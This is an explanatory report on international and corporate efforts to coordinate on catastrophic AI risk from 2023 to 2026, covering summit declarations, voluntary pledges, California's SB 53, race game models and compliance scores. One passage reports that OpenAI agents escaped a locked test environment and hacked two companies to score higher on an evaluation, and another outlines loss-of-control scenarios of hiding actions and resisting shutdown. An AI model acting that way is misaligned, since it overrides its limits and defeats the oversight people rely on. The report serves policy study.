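# How governments and AI companies have tried to coordinate on catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2026

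## What is being coordinated, and why it is hard

Governments and AI companies are trying to agree on limits, tests and warnings that would keep AI from causing catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage. The effort became international in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By late 2026 it included company pledges, government testing of new models, a few laws and a dialogue channel between the United States and China. Governments and companies still dispute whether companies or states should set the limits, what a shared limit would measure, and how anyone could check that the others comply.

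### What counts as a catastrophe

Most discussion of catastrophic AI risk concerns biological misuse, cyber misuse, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system altogether.

A general-purpose AI model can explain how to obtain and handle a pathogen, and can help a novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading models far outscored PhD-level experts on biology questions, of which the experts answered 38% correctly. It is uncertain how much danger these scores imply, because an attacker would still have to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult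 procedures, and the law stops researchers from testing the whole process. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

In cyberattacks, models find software flaws and write code to exploit them. One developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends that month, knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish on its own. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least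 two companies. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. It would require a system that can undermine oversight, tends to do so, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. OpenAI's agents broke out of their confinement, but nothing in the Axios account suggests that the company was unable to stop them. The severe scenarios involve systems that hide what they are doing, follow long-term plans, and keep running despite attempts to shut them down.

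California has turned these worries into a legal definition. Under its law SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

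- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available from other sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Oddly, a cyberattack that a person directs at every step falls outside the second item, however much the model helped, and a thousand small incidents do not count together as one catastrophe.

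Other definitions differ. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes involving more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is 20,000 times California's casualty threshold and 100 times its financial one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, gives no number and defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially threatening to humanity's long-term survival.

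Experts disagree widely about how likely catastrophic outcomes from AI are. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if current practices continued. That figure is an average of personal judgements, and financial loss or the collapse of democratic institutions could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction this century at roughly 3%. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), a senior safety researcher at Anthropic warned in September 2026 of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Some experts consider loss of control implausible. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what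 future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### The parties

The main companies involved are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of the time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing power, or compute, that goes into a model. These companies know far more about their unreleased models than outsiders do.

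Governments can impose legal requirements, whereas companies can only make promises. The United States and China matter most, because each is home to leading developers and regards the other as its chief competitor. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, so others must act on its findings.

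International forums bring these parties together. After Bletchley, leaders met in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in 2026, and the United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. At such meetings, leaders can agree on shared wording more easily than they can set up systems that work in practice. The World Internet Conference group assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

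The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. So the people most exposed if coordination fails mostly take no part in it.

### Kinds of agreement

Journalists often use "agreement" for anything from a press release to a statute. These documents differ in who takes on an obligation and what happens to a party that breaks it.

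| Kind | Who takes on the obligation | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments that endorse a statement of shared aims | Criticism and embarrassment |
| Voluntary commitment | A company or state that makes a public promise | Damage to reputation; no court or agency can enforce the promise as such |
| Testing agreement | A developer and an AI safety institute, or two institutes | The other side can end the cooperation |
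| Technical standard | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Loss of the claim to conform, unless a law or contract requires conformity |
| Law | Everyone within its scope and jurisdiction | Fines, court orders or other penalties |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | Whatever the treaty provides and the other states are willing to carry out |

In practice, one kind can turn into another. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, specifying the safeguards that each dangerous capability triggers. Bengio and colleagues describe most such risk management as voluntary. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, which makes a company's own commitments legally binding. Technical standards can also gain legal force. California may designate a federal standard as an alternative way to meet parts of SB 53, and a developer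 that chooses this option violates state law if it fails to meet the standard.

A legally binding rule may carry only a modest penalty. While SB 53 was still a bill, amendments cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A public promise also has some force. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe it as a relatively weak commitment device. A party that breaks its word loses credibility, which makes breaking it a little less attractive. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes once a state believes its survival depends on winning.

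### A race between two players

A simple game shows why parties that all fear a catastrophe would still need binding agreements to avoid one. Two developers, or two states, each choose whether to hold back on AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic result. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

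| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the row player gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the row player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so the player races whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because a player who believed the other's promise to hold back would still gain by racing. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty of more than one point for racing.

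Now suppose that racing alone is so dangerous that a catastrophe might well strike the racer too, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If the rival holds back, restraint now brings 3 and racing 2. If the rival races, racing still brings 1 and restraint 0. Each player therefore does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither player gains by breaking it, but mutual racing remains stable too. This game is called a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

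Let p be the probability one player assigns to the other holding back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3p, and racing has 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means each side must think the other is more likely than not to hold back (p above one half). A credible promise can therefore make restraint more likely in this game, and so can any means of detecting a cheat early.

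### What decides which game it is

Whether a government is in the trust dilemma or the prisoner's dilemma depends on its payoff for racing alone. That payoff depends on how large the risk is and how much a lead is worth, and there is real disagreement about both. Suppose a government values winning the race at 4 and a catastrophe at −16. If it thinks racing alone carries a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, and it is in the trust dilemma. If it puts the risk near zero, its expected payoff is close to 4, and it is in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that accepts the one-in-ten estimate but values winning at 8 is also in the prisoner's dilemma, because its expected payoff from racing alone is 5.6.

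Many of those involved talk as if a lead in AI were very valuable. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but have "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes joint action hard. Companies also have commercial reasons to want a lead. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, and they acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing alone.

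Fear of catastrophe may not discourage racing at all if the prize is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that the size of the shared danger does not affect whether a player waits. The simple game shows part of the reason. A player who is certain that the rival will race compares payoffs of 1 and 0, and a disaster that the rival may cause anyway lowers both equally.

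Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of a decisive prize but draw the opposite conclusion. If artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could defeat any army, rivals would have reason to attack the data centres before its builders finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and would give whoever ran it overwhelming power at home. On this view, racing alone is a poor outcome even for the winner. Their example assigns a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone and 1 to a mutual race. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This optimistic result depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. They also concede that fear can lead a state to race. For example,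 a state that saw a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that its rival would otherwise build one, would go ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

The temptation to race also depends on how close the rivals are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find it strongest when two states are nearly level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both do best to pause whatever the other does. The seven researchers acknowledge that the room for a self-interested pause "currently appears limited", though two of them work at the Future of Life Institute,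 which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, which the researchers chose in light of expert surveys.

Real rivals can also watch each other and adjust, which a model with a single choice between two options leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously set their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it grows more likely as the gap between capabilities and safety widens. Racing is the only stable pattern when the risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can be stable in between, much as in the trust dilemma. The firms in this model care only about profit, so concern for the public would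 make restraint easier. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away more tempting.

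## The first pledges and summits, 2023 and 2024

The agreements that governments and companies reached in 2023 and 2024 were declarations and voluntary commitments, with no penalty for breaking them. In July 2023, companies made a general promise to test new models. In May 2024, they went further and pledged not to build a model whose risks they could not contain.

### The White House commitments

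On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made eight voluntary commitments. As the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out, the companies promised to:

- subject models to red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour;
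- share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish a report on the capabilities, limitations and safety tests of each significant new model;
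- prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledge to red-team models matters most for catastrophic risk. Testers were to examine whether a model could make weapons easier to develop, find or exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. But the companies did not say what they would do if testers found such an ability. They also pledged to publish the results of their safety tests, except where disclosing a dangerous capability would be irresponsible.

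The commitments on particular models also covered only those more powerful overall than the models already on the market in July 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore release a new model as powerful as GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still keep its commitments. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published by PBS, that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

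The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were valuable, but only if binding regulation followed.

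### The Hiroshima code and its reporting scheme

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that does not include China, took up the same ideas under Japan's presidency in 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions, which include most of the American commitments. The G7 added that developers should monitor their systems for incidents and misuse after release, publish their risk management policies, help develop international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The code also lists more risks to test for, including models that train other models and events that set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

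Under the code, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. But the G7 did not specify what counts as "substantial", and it let each jurisdiction decide how to implement the code. Like the White House, the G7 presented its code as a stopgap while governments worked on more lasting rules.

In 2024, however, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, to find a way to monitor voluntary use of the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google,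 Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies, but not Meta.

Organisations report on their own practices, and the OECD publishes the reports. It received 25 in 2025. In May 2026 it introduced a simpler version aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses, and by then more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* records another 31 reports between June and September. The new version combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement or certification. The scheme has also broadened towards companies that only use advanced AI. This brings in more reports, but governments learn little more from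 them about the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### Bletchley

China was among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to a declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later. These governments acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised that people might fail to keep AI systems in line with human intentions.

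The governments made modest commitments, none of which required a country to pass a law or test a model. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of safety research, and meet again in 2024. Each would develop its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances. The governments said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those developers to be open about how they measured and reduced the dangers.

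DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* recounts that China sent a delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, despite some fierce opposition to its participation. Two weeks earlier, Beijing had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots.

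A second agreement at the summit covered testing and did not include China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, alongside companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators tested frontier models before and after release. They planned to share results, where they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be in use. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

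The statement did not commit any company to hand over a model by a certain date or to wait for test results before releasing it, and it gave governments no power to block a release. Governments would cooperate with others that had "aligned interests", which left them free to exclude China. China had no part in the testing plan, although it had agreed that frontier AI might be catastrophic.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

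The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, and in an annex they said they aimed to build an international network for AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union then issued a longer statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements.

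The ministers were more specific about danger than the governments at Bletchley had been. They saw a severe risk in models that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and in models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies had promised to set their own thresholds in the meantime.

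### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese company. By February 2025 the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, according to MLex (2025).

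The companies reaffirmed almost everything in the White House commitments. They also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, now usually called a frontier safety policy, before the French summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight clauses, and the first four contain the main obligations.

1. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
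2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models are to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of intolerable situations. Trusted outsiders contribute, including the government of the company's home country "as appropriate".
3. It explains how it will find and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
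4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning what remains after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

Under the other clauses, companies must keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, and tell the public how they are carrying them out. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or commercial information whose sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society of publishing it, but should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models.

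The fourth clause was the main advance because it tied a halt to a stated threshold, which neither the White House commitments nor the Hiroshima code did. It applies to development as well as release, so a company that hits its limit halfway through training has to stop, even if it never meant to sell the model.

### One model under the Seoul commitments

Suppose a company is building a model that is good at biology and worries that it could help novices make a dangerous pathogen. The company tests whether novices can plan how to make one, giving some access to the model and others only a search engine. In its safety framework, it defines the risk as intolerable if the share who produce a workable plan is at least 20 percentage points higher in the group with the model.

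In the tests, 10% of novices succeed with the search engine and 45% with the unprotected model, a difference of 35 percentage points, which is well over the threshold. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters, after which 22% succeed. The difference is now 12 points, so the company may release the model. Then a red team finds a way around the filters, and the success rate rises to 40%, a difference of 30 points. The company must repair its safeguards before release or, if it cannot, abandon the model.

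The company has real obligations here, but it has made most of the important choices itself.

| Issue | What the commitments require | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Publish it, explain the choice and give examples | Whether it is 5, 20 or 50 points, and whether to measure novices at all |
| Timing of tests | Assess the risk before release | Whether it is appropriate to test before or during training |
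| Testers | Consider outside results "as appropriate" | Whom to invite, and how hard they try to defeat the safeguards |
| Safeguards | Keep the residual risk below the threshold | Whether 12 points or 30 is the better estimate of that risk |
| The halt | Stop if no mitigation can work | When to give up looking for one |
| Later changes | Explain them publicly | Whether to raise the threshold |

A rival with a 40-point threshold could release the same model without any safeguards, since 35 is below 40, and both companies would have kept their promise. The first company could also respond to the red team's discovery by raising its threshold to 35 points. The signatories said their approaches might change as the science developed, and promised only to announce and explain such changes.

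The commitments also do not specify what information governments would receive before training. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists items that could be shared, such as the expected dates and computing power of the training run, the location of the computing cluster, and whether the company expects the model to approach a threshold.

### The case for voluntary pledges and the case against

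The obvious objection is that companies would be setting the limits on their own conduct. The law firm Freshfields explained in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company's framework would set out the risks "deemed by it" to be intolerable. Tech Monitor pointed out that the parties had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds.

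Competition makes this problem worse. If the cautious company in the example holds its model back while its rival releases one just as dangerous, the cautious company is like the player who holds back alone in the prisoner's dilemma. Each company therefore has a reason to set its threshold at least as high as its competitors'.

Some who welcomed the commitments also wanted more. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng called for "interoperable" thresholds that would protect other people as well as a company's own users. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

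One supporter, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Once a company has published a threshold of 20 points, critics can ask why its rival chose 40, and a legislature can later require both to follow what they published, as California did in SB 53. This works only if the thresholds are precise enough for someone to notice a breach. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not give outsiders a right to check.

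Governments also had few quick alternatives. Binding American legislation would take time to pass, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), and the pledges offered some accountability in the meantime. It was unclear what a law should require. The White House commitments describe testing models for safety and dangerous capabilities as an open area of scientific inquiry, and the governments at Bletchley conceded that nobody fully understood what the models could do. Markus Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called regulators' difficulty in keeping up with the technology "a really, really big problem", Aaj English TV reported.

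A pledge could also cover companies in more countries than any one government's laws could. The Seoul signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed even though the Chinese government did not join the Seoul agreements. Singer argued that companies could use such pledges as a temporary measure while the US and Chinese governments struggled to agree on anything permanent, though he did not regard them as a replacement for regulation.

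These are good reasons to begin with pledges, and they explain why a government might accept weak ones. They don't justify stopping there, because a company's incentive to loosen its threshold grows as its models become more valuable.

### China's industry pledges

Most leading Chinese developers had still made no safety pledges by the autumn of 2024. In December, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which takes guidance from the industry ministry, organised the commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced them.

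The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains six commitments. Companies would:

- appoint a safety team and a responsible leader, and manage risks throughout development and deployment;
- red-team models before releasing or updating them;
- protect training data and users' data;
- secure the hardware and software on which their systems run;
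- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks;
- research the safety of frontier applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" in them.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, and Singer found the wording identical in places. The main difference is that Chinese signatories promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but not to stop developing a model that exceeded them. The company in the example could have measured an increase of 35 points and released its model without breaking the Chinese pledges. The testing commitment emphasises performance in fields such as education, healthcare and finance, and does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

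The Chinese pledges, however, go into more detail about data and infrastructure, and they include safety measures for openly released models such as DeepSeek's. Singer suggests that Beijing avoided red lines because it wanted AI to strengthen the economy and did not want to seem to be starting another crackdown on technology companies.

A voluntary pledge may also mean something different in China, where a company that signs one backed by the industry ministry has reason to suspect that regulation will follow. The same industry alliance helped produce a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. The White House also indicated to American companies in 2023 that regulation would follow, but it could not turn a pledge into law without Congress.

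Singer hoped that the Chinese signatories would join the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI did so within weeks, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. In July 2025 CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety organisations, issued an expanded version of the domestic pledges, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It adds a commitment to international cooperation and includes a request that companies assess and prevent misuse of frontier AI in high-risk situations. CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. The framework still contains no promise to halt development, and it omits the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements.

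## Whether companies kept their pledges

Most leading developers published the safety policies they had promised and tested their models for dangerous abilities. But by mid-2026, four of them had weakened their promises to stop if a model proved too dangerous. The evidence comes largely from documents the companies wrote themselves, because none of the pledges gave outsiders a right to inspect the companies' conduct.

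### Scores against the White House commitments

Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by the end of 2024, with Apple the last to sign. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point only if those publications showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

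The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The results were worse on some of the commitments that matter most for catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger named in the commitments. The same two were the only ones to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) test their models directly. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual scores work out at 17%.)

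A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might, for example, guard its weights well without disclosing how. Scores could also overstate what a company did. Meta earned a point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies would have done the same things without a pledge. They recommended that future commitments require companies to report what they did, for instance after six months.

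### Who published a safety policy

One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In a later edition, METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having policies.

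In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the signatories, still listed six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

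METR compared companies' written policies and found that the first three all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and all included an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Comparing policies can show that companies make similar promises, but not that any company ran the tests it described.

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR listed the framework from Elon Musk's company xAI only as a draft. xAI later published a fuller version, but expert reviewers found in 2026 that it did not identify who had authority to make decisions or any body to audit or oversee the company. It also had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This is a more serious failing than missing the deadline, because the Seoul signatories had promised to set out what they would do when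 a model reached a threshold.

### The AI Safety Index

Those reviewers were grading companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They drew on public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. On the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 1.

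The top three had scored almost the same in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, in December 2025. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. Some of the decline among the others may reflect new indicators on harmful incidents and military use.

No company had run a trial, like the earlier example with novices, to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Hardly any had obtained a genuinely independent review of their safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff were using the model widely before outside testers had finished. It also told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. Companies did report some progress on sharing information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information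 about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had shared such information, but it did not reveal which companies had shared what.

The Institute cannot verify companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are true. It acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Its grades also measure more than compliance, so a company could keep every promise it made and still receive a poor grade. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, a policy the Institute itself campaigns for, and another records whether the company answered the Institute's questionnaire.

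### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet. Two weeks later Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google published a short model card about a month after the release. On 28 April it added that external testers had evaluated the model, but did not name them.

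In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025). They also complained that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government agencies had tested the model (PauseAI, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5.

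In a background document, PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul clause on testing before release, but of explicitly violating the clause on openness about outside testers. The distinction is sound. A late report does not prove that the tests were late, and Google maintained that it had tested the model during development. But the signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part, and Google had declined to answer a simple question about this. Because the clause set no deadline, Google could argue that its statement to TIME fulfilled the promise. People used the model for weeks before anyone outside Google could read about its safety tests.

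### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger protection against misuse and theft. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

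Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

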